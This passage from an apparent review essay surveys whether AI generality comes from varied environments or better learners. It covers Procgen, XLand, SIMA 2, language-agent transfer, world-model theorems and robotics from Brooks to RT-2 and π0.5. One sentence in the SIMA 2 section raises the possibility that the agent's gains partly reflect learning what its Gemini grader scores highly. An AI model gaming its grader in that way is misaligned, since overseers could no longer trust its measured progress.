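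Training scores can hide this problem. In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on levels in a fixed order, and an agent had to complete each level to reach the next. Most agents seemed to make good progress, but when they were given levels in a random order, it became clear that they had learned almost nothing about playing the game in general.

The learner mattered too, since larger networks did better on unseen levels after the same training. The skill Procgen measured was still narrow, because an agent that had practised on 100,000 mazes could solve new mazes but could not play any of the other 15 games.

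DeepMind's XLand (2021) varied the goals as well as the layouts. Its players move around a simulated 3D landscape and receive goals made from simple relations, such as standing near a purple cube while out of the opponent's sight. Each agent in the last round of training trained on 3.4 million different tasks across about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds. The system chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent, and agents did worse without this selection. DeepMind then tested the agents on new tasks, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. The agents earned some reward on all the automatically generated test tasks except a handful that even a person could not do. Earning some reward is a weak standard, but a program like AlphaStar would not have earned any in a new game.

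In 2023 DeepMind trained AdA (Adaptive Agent) in a new version of XLand with more than 10<sup>40</sup> possible tasks. The rules now varied too. For example, two objects might turn into a third when they touched, and the agent often had to discover this by experiment. AdA got several attempts at each task, and on hand-made tasks it had not trained on, it improved between attempts about as quickly as people did. Variety helped again, as agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better on new ones than agents trained on 200 million.

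AdA's performance also depended on its memory, which was a transformer. Versions with an older kind of memory network did clearly worse in the same worlds. AdA's results therefore give some support to both moderate explanations, because making the worlds more varied and improving the learner each helped when the other was held fixed.

Procgen, XLand and AdA added different kinds of variety, and researchers now loosely call all of them "environment scaling". Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) propose stricter terms in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*. For an agent that learns to book train tickets on one website, collecting more recordings of bookings is trajectory scaling, and asking for different journeys, budgets and dates is task scaling. They reserve "environment scaling" for changes to the rules that determine the effects of the agent's actions, such as building other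 booking systems where the buttons do different things and cancelling a ticket has different consequences.

By this standard, Procgen scaled tasks, since its levels change only the starting conditions of a game with fixed rules. XLand (2021) also mostly scaled tasks, with a much wider range of goals, while AdA's training varied the rules themselves. Zhang and colleagues argue that agents learn to cope with new rules only by meeting many sets of rules, because an agent trained under only one set has no need to infer it. AdA is consistent with this, but theirs is a position paper, and they present the argument as a call to action. The distinction between new tasks and new worlds is also partly a matter of convention, because AdA's changing rules could equally count as starting conditions in one large simulator whose code never changes. Zhang and colleagues address this by counting two worlds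 as different only if some way of acting would produce different observations or feedback in them.

All of XLand's worlds share the same physics, controls and visual style. AdA's success therefore shows that an agent can learn to adapt within one very large family of worlds, but not whether it could adapt to worlds outside that family.

### SIMA 2 in generated worlds

Commercial video games differ from one another far more than XLand's worlds do, because different studios made them. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) uses seven of them, under licence, and three research environments. The games include *No Man's Sky*, in which the player explores planets, and *Goat Simulator 3*. The SIMA 2 agent receives only the screen image and acts only through a keyboard and mouse. Its core is Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller language and image models, which the team trained further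 on recordings of people playing and then by reinforcement learning.

The team kept *Minecraft* and *ASKA*, a Viking survival game first released in June 2024, for testing. SIMA 2 completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 *Minecraft* categories. Its predecessor SIMA 1, which did not have Gemini at its core, did so in only two: digging up dirt and fighting a spider. People who had never played the games succeeded on their first attempts at about 19% of a sample of *Minecraft* tasks and 32% of a sample from *ASKA*. The SIMA Team warns against comparing these figures directly with the agent's, partly because people failed mostly by running out of time, while the agent failed mostly by exploring badly. People also learned so fast that after two or three tasks they no longer counted as beginners.

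This breadth depended on Gemini as well as the games. Without gameplay training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at only 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%. SIMA 1, which had gameplay training but not Gemini, succeeded about half as often as SIMA 2. Much of SIMA 2's skill thus appeared only when Gemini and gameplay training were combined, as in the invented example of the old and new learners in poor and rich environments. The comparison between SIMA 1 and SIMA 2 is rough, because the training methods and the set of games also changed.

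Gemini is a better learner, but it has also already trained on an enormous environment of text and images, including a great deal about *Minecraft*. When SIMA 2 recognises a zombie in a game it has never played, it may be relying on that training. *ASKA* is a better test in this respect because it was so new.

The cleanest experiment in the paper uses the same agent, SIMA 2, throughout and varies the worlds it acts in. Genie 3, another Google DeepMind system, generates worlds from a description and updates the picture as the player moves. The team used it to create realistic city scenes for training and natural scenes for testing. Gemini set the tasks, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and scored each attempt out of 100. SIMA 2 then trained on its own scored attempts. Its scores rose on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more. More importantly, its scores also rose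 on most of the tasks in natural scenes, such as walking to a red mushroom, even though it had not practised in those scenes.

This is what the moderate environmental explanation predicts, though the experiment tests only a small part of it. Most of the tasks involved finding something and walking to it, with the same controls, in worlds from the same generator. By Zhang and colleagues' standard, the city and the forest may differ more in appearance than in rules. If Gemini also scored the final tests, as it did in *ASKA*, some of the improvement could come from learning what Gemini scores highly. No comparison group practised equally long in a single city, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from variety rather than practice.

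The same method let the agent improve within an unfamiliar game, *ASKA*. At first it succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, but eventually it succeeded at all of them and scored higher on average than experienced players. Learning in a new world is different from transferring skills to it, but it also matters for general intelligence, since people need practice in a new job too. However, the agent took repeated rounds of training to improve, whereas the human beginners improved within a few tasks.

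Training in a wider range of worlds gave SIMA 2 new skills but made it slightly worse at some things the original Gemini model could do. Compared with that model, its score fell by 8% on a programming test, 15% on a mathematics competition and nearly 20% on difficult science questions. The SIMA Team calls these reductions modest, and they are small compared with the total loss of conversational ability that other researchers have seen after training on actions alone. But they occurred even though the team had mixed in the kind of data Gemini was originally trained on to prevent such losses.

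### When practice in one world damages skill in others

The same problem is starker in language agents, which act by writing commands. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained a language model in one text-based world at a time and tested it in three others. In ALFWorld, the agent does household chores. In SciWorld, it handles objects in a similar way, but in a laboratory and with longer experiments. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes without getting them stuck. The model was the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which is small by current standards. It had some preliminary training on every world except Sokoban.

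The table gives the percentage of tasks the model completed. Each figure for the training world is the starting score plus the gain that Liu and colleagues report.

| Training world | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
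| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Every model became much better in the world it was trained in and worse in all three others. The household agent almost quadrupled its score on chores, but its laboratory score fell from 18 to 10, even though the two worlds call for similar actions. In this experiment, one training world was better than another only in that it lowered scores elsewhere less.

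By that measure SciWorld was best, followed by Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld. Liu and colleagues explain this order by two properties. Information richness is how much an agent has to read at each step, which was about 3,100 characters in Sokoban and WebShop, 2,900 in SciWorld and 1,600 in ALFWorld. Planning complexity is how long a chain of actions the tasks require. They measure it by the average length of the starting model's attempts, which was 34 steps in WebShop and 42 to 44 in the others. SciWorld and Sokoban are high or fairly high on both properties. Realism did not seem to matter, since Sokoban, an abstract box puzzle, did less damage than ALFWorld, a realistic household.

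Four worlds are very few to support a conclusion like this, and Liu and colleagues call their evidence indicative. Neither property alone puts the worlds in the right order, and with so few cases it is easy to find two properties that together do. The measure of planning complexity is also doubtful. It counts a failed attempt as 50 steps, the maximum, and the starting model failed most of the time. The measure ranks the worlds in the same order as the model's failure rate does, so it may simply measure difficulty.

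The researchers also ran an experiment that changed only one property. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant text to what the agent read, such as a remark that the wall is blue or that a monitor shows a shopping page. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same. Average success in the other worlds rose by 33% (in relative terms) for the model trained in WebShop, 7% for ALFWorld and 6% for Sokoban. This is much better evidence that richness helps, since the learner and the task were the same. But the added text mostly reduced the losses. Only one of the nine scores in unfamiliar worlds ended above the starting model's. The model trained in the noisy WebShop did slightly better at household chores.

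Changing the learner also helped. Letting the model reason step by step before acting did not always improve its results in the training world, but it preserved more of the model's skill in the other worlds. The moderate conceptual explanation would predict this kind of benefit, though here too the benefit was mainly a smaller loss of skill.

Liu and colleagues trained in one world at a time, so they did not test whether training in many worlds together would have produced gains. The Procgen results suggest that it might, because agents trained on only a few levels do badly on new ones, and four worlds is also a small number. Together, the experiments show clear transfer to new levels of the same game and to new tasks in the same family of worlds. They also show some transfer to new games that share controls and basic activities with the old ones, at least for agents that start from a model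 like Gemini. None of these studies shows that practice in games or simulated shops makes an agent better at something quite different, such as mathematics.

### Learning from experience, and who builds the worlds

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Rich Sutton, who wrote the essay "The Bitter Lesson", think the next large advance will come from agents that gather their own data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they accept that human data has made language models general enough for a single model to write poetry and solve physics problems. But TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) summarises their view that progress from human data alone is slowing. An agent that learns by imitation can absorb what people already know, but it has no way to find out whether they are wrong. If it can also act and see the results, it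 can discover things that nobody has written down.

Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error in a program that checks proofs. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from a continuous stream of experience over months or years, with rewards that come from the world rather than from a person's opinion of the agent's plan. For example, a health assistant could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep.

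Their proposal depends on algorithms as well as environments. In a passage quoted by the newsletter Turing Post, they say that current technology, "with appropriately chosen algorithms", is already a sufficient foundation. An agent that learns continuously for years is a different kind of learner from one that stops when its training ends. SIMA 2's practice in *ASKA* is an early version of the idea, and it shows how hard it is to stop relying on human data. The agent generated its own experience, but it had first learned from human players, and Gemini, which learned largely from human text, set its tasks and scored its attempts.

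Agents that learn from experience also need environments to practise in. In September 2025 TechCrunch reported that a small industry was building these for language agents. A typical environment might simulate a web browser in which the agent has to buy a pair of socks from an online shop, with a reward if it buys suitable ones. The suppliers included start-ups such as Mechanize and Prime Intellect, as well as companies such as Surge and Mercor that had previously sold labelled data. TechCrunch also cited a report in The Information that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than a billion dollars on environments over the following year. The report suggests that at least one leading laboratory regarded environments as a serious constraint, much as Ngo had expected.

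It is hard to make enough environments with different rules. Liu and colleagues note that simulators are expensive to build, sometimes impossible to build for a company's private systems, and often confined to a particular website or workflow. A thousand shopping sites with the same layout would mostly add tasks rather than new rules. Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to produce new rules automatically. The first is to have programs write the environments, as EnvScaler does with new sets of tools and AutoEnv does with different underlying rules. The second is to train a model such as Genie 3 to generate worlds directly.

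Environments written as code are easier to control and check, but learned ones can cover much more. An error in a learned simulator, however, becomes part of the world the agent trains in. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, points out that simulators learned from data are only approximately correct and can be wildly wrong about situations unlike those in the data. These situations matter most for an agent meant to handle the unfamiliar. For example, a generated kitchen may look perfect while its pans behave unlike real ones, and an agent that practises there will learn that incorrect behaviour.

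### A world that is always bigger

Even an unlimited supply of accurate worlds might not be enough, because an agent can remember only so much of what it learns. In 2024 Khurram Javed and Rich Sutton proposed the big world hypothesis, that the world is always much larger than the agent, so the agent can never learn the best response to everything. The agent should therefore keep adapting and use its limited capacity for whatever it currently faces, which Sutton calls tracking. A taxi driver does something similar by paying attention to the current roadworks and forgetting last month's.

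Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* that building a larger agent would not help, because an agent is part of its world. They model the world as a computation that can run any program, and the agent as one finite program inside it. In Conway's Game of Life, where simple rules turn the squares of an infinite grid black or white, the agent would be a pattern of squares that is always smaller than the grid. They define a goal for such an agent, roughly to keep behaving in new ways that it can predict from its past experience. An agent that stops learning does worse at this than it could have.

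They also tested neural networks on a task built around this goal. Ordinary deep networks struggled to keep adapting. Deep linear networks, which are simpler and less expressive, did better, and they improved as they got larger. This suggests that ordinary deep networks have a weakness that no choice of training worlds would fix. However, the task comes from their own definition of adaptation, so it is unclear how far the result applies to other kinds of learning.

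If the big world hypothesis is right, a laboratory cannot produce general intelligence by training an agent in enough worlds and then freezing it, because training will always leave out some situations. The hypothesis does not rule out general intelligence itself, since people are also far smaller than the world and manage by learning as they go. Some researchers are more optimistic about how much of the world a fixed network can capture. Jeen contrasts the hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that deep networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The two hypotheses conflict less than they seem to, because a good model of the world's general patterns could still omit most of its details.

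### What a competent agent must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works, whatever its design or training. This limits how far we can take the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour does not require an internal model, because the world is its own best model. A robot can, for example, look at the table again instead of remembering where the cup is.

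Their proof shows how to extract that knowledge from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot works in a building with a sticky door, which opens on an unknown fraction *p* of pushes. An experimenter gives the robot a goal that it can meet by pushing the door 100 times and having it open either at most 30 times or more than 30 times. The robot's first action commits it to one of these outcomes, and a competent robot will generally choose the likelier one. The experimenter then repeats the test with 31, 32 and so on. If the robot switches from "more than" to "at most" at about 70, *p* must be about 0.7. By setting similar goals for every action in every situation, the experimenter can reconstruct the rules of the whole environment without looking inside the robot.

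The accuracy of the result depends on two numbers. One is *n*, the largest number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle. The other is *δ*, the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent: its chance of success is always at least (1 − *δ*) times the best achievable chance. If *p* is the true probability that an action has a certain result, the error in the reconstructed probability is at most

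√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

For *p* = 0.5 and an agent with *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of up to 11 steps, 0.07 for 101 steps and 0.02 for 1,001 steps. A much worse agent, with only a tenth of the best achievable chance of success, still has an error of at most 0.07 if its goals run to 1,001 steps. So an agent that can pursue very long goals, even with frequent failures, must contain a fairly accurate model. It may still know little about rare events, because errors about them do little harm to its results.

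Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a small artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. With more experience, the agents could handle longer goals, and the reconstructed model became more accurate at about the rate the theorem predicts. This held even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence. They also proved that single-step goals are an exception, because an agent can be perfect at choosing actions for their immediate results and still reveal nothing about the probabilities involved.

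The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its rules never change, that the agent can see everything relevant and that it can get from any state to any other. Real environments rarely meet these conditions. Richens and colleagues expect the requirements to be stricter in more realistic settings, but have not proved this. "World model" here means only that information about the environment is present in the agent's behaviour, and the agent need not use that information to plan.

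### Why the missing part and the missing environment may be the same

Suppose an agent does well on short tasks but fails on long, unfamiliar ones. A supporter of the conceptual explanation might say that it lacks a world model, the component Goldfeder and colleagues emphasise. A supporter of the environmental explanation might say that its training never required long chains of actions. The theorem implies that both could describe the same fault. An agent rewarded only for immediate results does not need a world model, but if training makes an agent competent at many long goals, it will have acquired one, whether or not anybody designed it to.

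This weakens a simple version of each explanation. Researchers may not have to understand world models or build them in by hand, because any agent that succeeds in a demanding enough environment must have one. But even a rich environment cannot make an agent generally competent unless the agent can learn an accurate model of how the world works.

The theorem applies only to agents that are already competent, so it does not settle which side has the better remedy. Ngo's hard paths hypothesis gives reason to doubt that ordinary training would ever produce such agents. A fair test would train an ordinary learner and a learner with a built-in world model in the same demanding worlds with equal compute. If the ordinary learner did as well, the environment would have supplied the missing world model, but if only the other learner succeeded, designers would have had to build it in.

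The proof does favour easy paths in one respect, because it needs only a small set of quite simple either-or tasks for a single agent. Richens and colleagues suggest that the mental abilities that world models support may therefore not need a special explanation, such as the demands of living in large social groups, which Ngo listed as a possible ingredient. But a task that is simple to state can still be hard to learn, especially for an animal that may not survive its first mistake.

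The theorem is about an agent that handles many goals in one world. Earlier work by Richens and Tom Everitt showed that an agent that adapts to a large enough range of changes in its world must know what causes what, which is strictly more knowledge than it needs for many goals in one world. For example, a robot might know that the lights and heating in a building always come on together without knowing whether one switches on the other. That is enough for any goal as long as the wiring stays the same, but if an electrician changes the wiring, the robot needs to know which controlled which. Training on more tasks under fixed rules would never force it to learn this, while training under many different rules might. This gives some theoretical support to Zhang and colleagues' claim that worlds with new rules are more valuable than new tasks in old ones.

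The theorem implies that learning to handle long goals is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the setting. Much of the real world is too complex or unpredictable for anyone to model in advance, as the big world hypothesis holds. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent there has to do some of its learning on the spot, and it can learn no faster than the world responds. Engineers can run thousands of copies of a simulator at once, but a robot learning to fold a real shirt has to wait for each attempt to play out.

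## Robots: learning in the physical world

The strong environmental explanation holds that digital environments keep AI narrow. If so, a system that learns in the physical world should become more general. Since the 1980s researchers have built robots that partly test this prediction. The early ones were almost as specialised as chess programs. Recent ones are much more versatile, but a large part of their versatility comes from text and images on the web. Defenders of the explanation reply that no robot has had enough physical experience for a fair test.

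### The argument for a body

In the 1980s most AI researchers treated thinking as the manipulation of symbols. One part of a system would turn a camera image into a list of named objects, and another part would reason about the list. In a standard test problem, a program is given a description of some boxes, some bananas and what is above what, and has to work out how a monkey can use the boxes to reach the bananas. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, objected that the right description depends on the task. The description in the monkey problem, for example, would be useless for deciding whether the bananas were rotten.

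Brooks, who worked at MIT, proposed that an intelligent system has to get all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals as physical action. He called this the physical grounding hypothesis. He claimed that the world is its own best model because it is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot can keep looking instead of remembering.

People seem to do this too. *Alternative Essences of Intelligence* (Brooks, Breazeal and colleagues, 1998) cites an experiment in which people copied a pattern of blocks. When the experimenters changed the pattern while the subjects were looking away, they noticed only the most drastic changes, because they had been checking the pattern as they went instead of memorising it. A body can also make a task easier. Someone putting a jug of milk in the fridge lets the arm swing like a pendulum and only has to guide it.

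Hans Moravec observed that it is easier to make computers play checkers than to give them a one-year-old's perception and movement, a contrast now known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution. Natural selection has been refining perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things well without noticing how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old. People are not yet very good at it, which is why it feels hard and why a machine can match them without being especially sophisticated.

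Brooks drew a stronger conclusion from a similar timetable. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and the first vertebrates about 550 million years ago, but writing is less than 5,000 years old. He inferred that language and reasoning are fairly simple once an animal can move around and survive in a changing environment, and argued that AI researchers should therefore start with movement and perception.

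Hanson's lock-picking analogy is a problem for this inference, because the time evolution took over a hard step is weak evidence of how hard it was. Evolution's order may also not be the only possible one. An animal had to find food before it could benefit from language, but a computer program does not need food. Brooks considered a version of this objection, that symbols were the key invention and engineers could start with them. He answered that robots based on symbols performed worse than his own. This was reasonable evidence in 1990, but language models have since learned to write programs and solve mathematical problems without first learning to walk. Whether their words mean anything without a body is a separate question.

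Moravec's explanation has lasted better. AI systems can now do a working week's worth of some kinds of programming, while robots still have difficulty tidying an unfamiliar kitchen. But at least part of this difference has a simpler explanation. People can write down the rules of chess and have published vast amounts of code, whereas nobody can write down exactly how they pick up a wet glass.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embodied Intelligence* that interaction with the real world is essential for getting from narrow AI to general intelligence. They cite the psychologist Linda Smith, who holds that children's thinking develops through physical interaction, as when infants learn how objects behave by handling them. They also cite Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier, who argue that a body's shape, weight and friction produce some of its intelligent behaviour directly.

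These are good reasons to think that bodies matter to people, but they do not show that every intelligent system needs a body. Some of Jiang and colleagues' examples are also quite narrow, such as a cleaning robot that learns where dirt collects. They credit language models with helping robots connect words with affordances, the things an object allows a particular agent to do. If so, robots are getting part of their generality from digital training.

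*Intelligence without Robots*, an early reply to Brooks, argued that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, even for someone who wants to study complete agents in real environments. An operating system or a database is also a real environment, and experiments there are cheaper and easier to repeat. This position is close to the moderate environmental explanation, because it accepts that toy problems are a poor setting for AI but holds that there are better settings inside computers.

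### Robots built in layers

Brooks tested his ideas on robots with what he called a subsumption architecture. A conventional robot of the time passed information along a chain, from perception to a model of the world, then to a plan and finally to movement. Brooks instead built complete behaviours, each connecting sensors to motors, and stacked them in layers. His first robot of this kind, Allen, had three:

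1. The bottom layer avoided obstacles. Each sonar echo counted as a push away from the object that caused it, with the push four times weaker at twice the distance. Allen added up the pushes and moved in the resulting direction if the total was large enough. A separate reflex stopped it if something was directly ahead.
2. The middle layer made it wander. About every ten seconds it chose a random direction and combined this with the pushes from obstacles. The result replaced the bottom layer's command, but the stopping reflex continued to work as before.
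3. The top layer looked for distant places and headed towards them. Since the lower layers might steer Allen around a chair, the top layer measured how far the robot had actually moved and corrected its course.

With only the bottom layer, Allen sat in the middle of a room and scurried away from anyone who approached. Each new layer added a behaviour to a robot that already worked.

A later robot, Herbert, wandered around offices and took empty drink cans from people's desks. Its parts did not send one another messages. The part that found cans turned the robot to face one, and the part that controlled the arm started when it detected that the wheels had stopped. The hand closed whenever something came between its fingers, so if a person handed Herbert a can, it reacted as if it had found the can itself.

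*A Robot That Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network* (Brooks, 1989) describes Genghis, a six-legged, one-kilogram robot that could walk over rough ground and follow people by their body heat. The first layers of its network let it stand and walk without sensing anything. Later layers used force sensors to adapt to the ground, whiskers to lift its feet over obstacles and heat sensors to detect people. The robot's abilities improved as Brooks added to the network, which had no central model of the body or even of a single leg.

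These robots worked in real, untidy places with very little computing power, which supports Brooks's view that much everyday behaviour needs no detailed model. But another of his robots, Toto, had to travel to places it could not currently sense, so looking again was not enough and it needed a map. Brooks's group spread the map over many small processes, one for each landmark, with links between neighbours. This avoided a central model, but the map was still a model, as one would expect from Richens and colleagues' theorem for a robot that can reach many distant goals.

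The approach did not lead to general intelligence either. Herbert was unreliable, and there is no record of it ever retrieving a can from start to finish without a mistake. By the late 1990s no other subsumption robot had matched its abilities. Brooks had reported that each new ability in Genghis was a simple addition that left the existing network unchanged. Others found that upper layers interfered with the inner workings of lower ones, so a small change at the bottom could require redesigning the whole controller. In 1990 Brooks himself listed combining more than about a dozen behaviours as an unsolved problem.

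He also thought it unfair to dismiss his robots for what they couldn't do. Nobody complains that a medical program can't climb mountains, and an elephant's intelligence is worth studying even though elephants don't play chess. This is a fair defence of the robots as research, but by the same comparison they are narrow systems too. An elephant can learn far more than Genghis could.

Genghis is a poor test of the strong environmental explanation because engineers designed its behaviour by hand, much as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue. A physical environment cannot make a machine more general if the machine doesn't learn from it. Brooks hoped his hand-built networks would show what was needed to build larger ones automatically, but automatic construction was also on his list of unsolved problems.

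### Cog, a robot that was meant to develop like a child

Cog was a better test because it was supposed to learn. In *Building Brains for Bodies*, Brooks and Stein (1993) proposed a five-year project to build Cog, a humanoid robot with vision, hearing, skilled hands and the beginnings of language. Cog would use its bodily experience to learn progressively more abstract tasks. They took seriously George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's theory that people understand abstract ideas through physical ones, as when somebody "confronts" a fact. They therefore wanted Cog to have a symmetrical torso with sensors for strain and heat, so that it could feel imbalance, effort and relief.

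By 1998 Cog had a head, a torso and two arms, with 21 independent axes of movement. It had learned to flick its eyes to an object and to point at what it saw. The team reused what Cog had learned about moving its eyes, which made pointing easier to learn. Cog could also find faces and imitate a person nodding or shaking their head.

Each joint in Cog's arms had its own controller, which sensed only that joint and was connected to the others only through the arm itself. Cog could still turn a crank and play with a slinky, a long loose spring. When Cog held the slinky, its two arms moved in a shared rhythm because each sensed the other's pull, but without it they were uncoordinated. Brooks and colleagues argued that a real robot needs less computation than a simulated one, because the physical world supplies the gravity and friction that a simulation has to compute.

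None of this amounted to general intelligence, or to much language, though Cog's skills resembled some of a young infant's. In MIT News' *MIT team is building a humanoid robot*, Brian Scassellati, a graduate student on the project, said it was not clear what other tasks would become easier now that Cog could reach for things. When the team gave Cog a different head, the same software learned to move the new eyes, which showed that Cog could relearn a skill under new conditions. But in 1998 the team still listed using old skills in new contexts, the ability general intelligence most requires, as an open question.

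Brooks later wrote in *The relationship between matter and life* (2001) that AI did not seem as present or aware as even a simple animal, and he partly blamed the limited computers of the early years. Cog's first computer had room for 256 processors, each running at 16 megahertz, so a lack of compute could plausibly explain why Cog failed to develop further.

The other possibility was that something was missing from researchers' models of living things. In *Beyond Computation* (2002), Brooks said that in 2001 he had moved from building humanoid robots to studying the difference between living and non-living matter. Artificial systems modelled on biology were never as robust as real ones, and he suspected that researchers had overlooked something present in all living systems. He added that he didn't mean anything outside biology or chemistry. Brooks, the best-known advocate of giving AI a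 body, was therefore suggesting a form of the conceptual explanation.

### Robots that start from the web

Most leading robot systems now use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and produces movements. Engineers usually start with a model already trained on text and images from the web, then train it on recordings of robots, most of them steered by a person.

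Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) remains one of the clearest tests of how much web data helps robots learn. The researchers represented each movement as a short string of numbers, so that a model that produced text could also produce actions. They then tested differently trained versions on unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. The table gives each version's success rate.

| Model size | Robot data only | Web data, then robot data | Web data, then a mixture of both |
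|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion parameters | 9 | 42 | 44 |
| 55 billion parameters | not tested | 52 | 63 |

All these models controlled the same kind of robot and learned from the same robot recordings. For the smaller model, training first on web data raised the success rate from 9% to 42%. The strong environmental explanation doesn't predict this, since web data adds no physical experience. The gain came from a richer digital environment, although the models that used web data were also trained with much more compute.

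Web data did not teach RT-2 to move in new ways, however. Asked for something that could serve as a hammer, it could choose a rock, but it could only pick the rock up with movements like those in its robot data. Its developers said plainly that its physical skills went no further than that data. (Some critics deny that any robot could find a truly new use for an object. The rock is no answer to them, because people have often written about using stones as hammers.)

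In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model in homes that were not in its training data, on tasks such as putting dishes in the sink and making a bed. The training data included about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots in roughly 100 other homes, but these made up only 2.4% of the examples in the main phase of training. The other examples included recordings of other types of robot and of robots in laboratories, as well as images and text from the web.

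The company then removed one source at a time. Without the data from other robots and other settings, π0.5 became clearly worse at tidying up. Removing the web data did not clearly affect tidying, but it made the robot worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of objects. Even that version had started from a model trained on the web, so the comparison understates what the web contributed. Roughly, the web data helped the robot work out which object someone meant, and varied physical experience helped it handle the object.

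π0.5 also did better as the number of training homes rose. With about 100 homes, it performed almost as well in a new home as a model that had trained in that home. This is the Procgen result again, this time in real kitchens and bedrooms, and it supports the moderate environmental explanation. The company was testing familiar skills in new places, though, and said that it was not trying to teach new skills. It also acknowledged that the robot often made mistakes.

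Results from outside the companies are more modest. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested a version of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, in more than 300 trials on their own robot. On average, it got about 42% of the way through a task. That would have been remarkable a few years earlier, because the researchers had not trained the model further for their laboratory, but it is not good enough for a household robot.

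Robots can now also transfer some skills between bodies. Google DeepMind reported in September 2025 that Gemini Robotics 1.5 could control three quite different robots, including a humanoid, and that some skills it had learned on one robot worked on another without further training. These results suggest that at least some physical skills do not depend closely on a robot's particular body, although Brooks and Stein had expected thought to do so.

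A stronger test would be whether physical experience improves skills unrelated to movement, such as arithmetic or conversation. There is little sign of this so far. When Google built PaLM-E in 2023 by training language models further on images and robot data, even the largest version lost about 4% of its performance at generating language, and the smallest lost about 87%.

Physical practice can make a robot better at a task. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence had robots practise tasks such as making espresso and folding laundry, learning from their own attempts and from human corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, they got more than twice as much done per hour and failed about half as often. But the company trained a separate version of the model for each task, so this resembles AlphaZero's progress at Go more than a step towards general intelligence.

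### How much experience would be a fair test?

Defenders of the strong explanation can reply that robots have been trained on very little data from the physical world. Jiang and colleagues call data collection a critical bottleneck for robots that a single network controls from camera to motor. For comparison, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model.

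That is nearly 900 million hours. Physical Intelligence's 400 hours of household recordings are about one two-millionth of that. In November 2025, the company Generalist AI announced that it had collected 270,000 hours of people and robots handling real objects and was adding 10,000 hours a week. Goldberg's figure is still more than 3,000 times larger, and at that rate the company would need well over 1,500 years to reach it. An hour of handling objects is not equivalent to an hour of reading, so these ratios are only a rough guide.

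Robots may lack the right kind of data as well as enough of it. Brooks argued in a 2025 essay that humanoid robots will not learn to use their hands skilfully from video, because video leaves out touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and most robot recordings contain no comparable touch data. If he is right, even a billion hours of video might not be a fair test of what a robot can learn from having a body.

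Children need far less experience, which weakens this reply. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and Generalist AI's collection is already about 17 times as long. A child has touch and can choose what to try next, which makes each hour more useful. Still, if robots need thousands of times as much experience as children do, their learning algorithms are probably missing something, as the conceptual explanation holds. Defenders of embodiment can answer that a child's brain benefits from hundreds of millions of years of evolution, all of it in the physical world. But engineers might be able to build in what evolution provided, or supply part of it by training on text.

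Simulation is the obvious way to get more experience quickly, and generated worlds such as those of Genie 3 may eventually help. But if a robot became general mainly through simulated practice, that would be a problem for the strong environmental explanation, because the robot's generality would have come from a digital environment. Goldberg prefers to start with robots that conventional engineering has already made useful, such as parcel sorters, and to let them collect data as they work. This would provide real physical experience, although a parcel-sorting robot would learn little beyond handling parcels.

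## Language models: learning from text

The web data that made robots more versatile had already produced systems with broader abilities than any robot. A language model learns mainly from text and has no body, yet a single model can translate, write programs and answer exam questions in dozens of subjects. This counts against the strong environmental explanation. The implications for the two moderate explanations are less clear, because language models combined a new environment, a huge and varied collection of text, with a new learner, the transformer. Researchers have since varied each while keeping the other fixed.

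### Why predicting text takes many skills

Most of a language model's training consists of predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage. Given the start of the passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that follows. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1/100 gives a loss of 4.6. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over billions or trillions of tokens.

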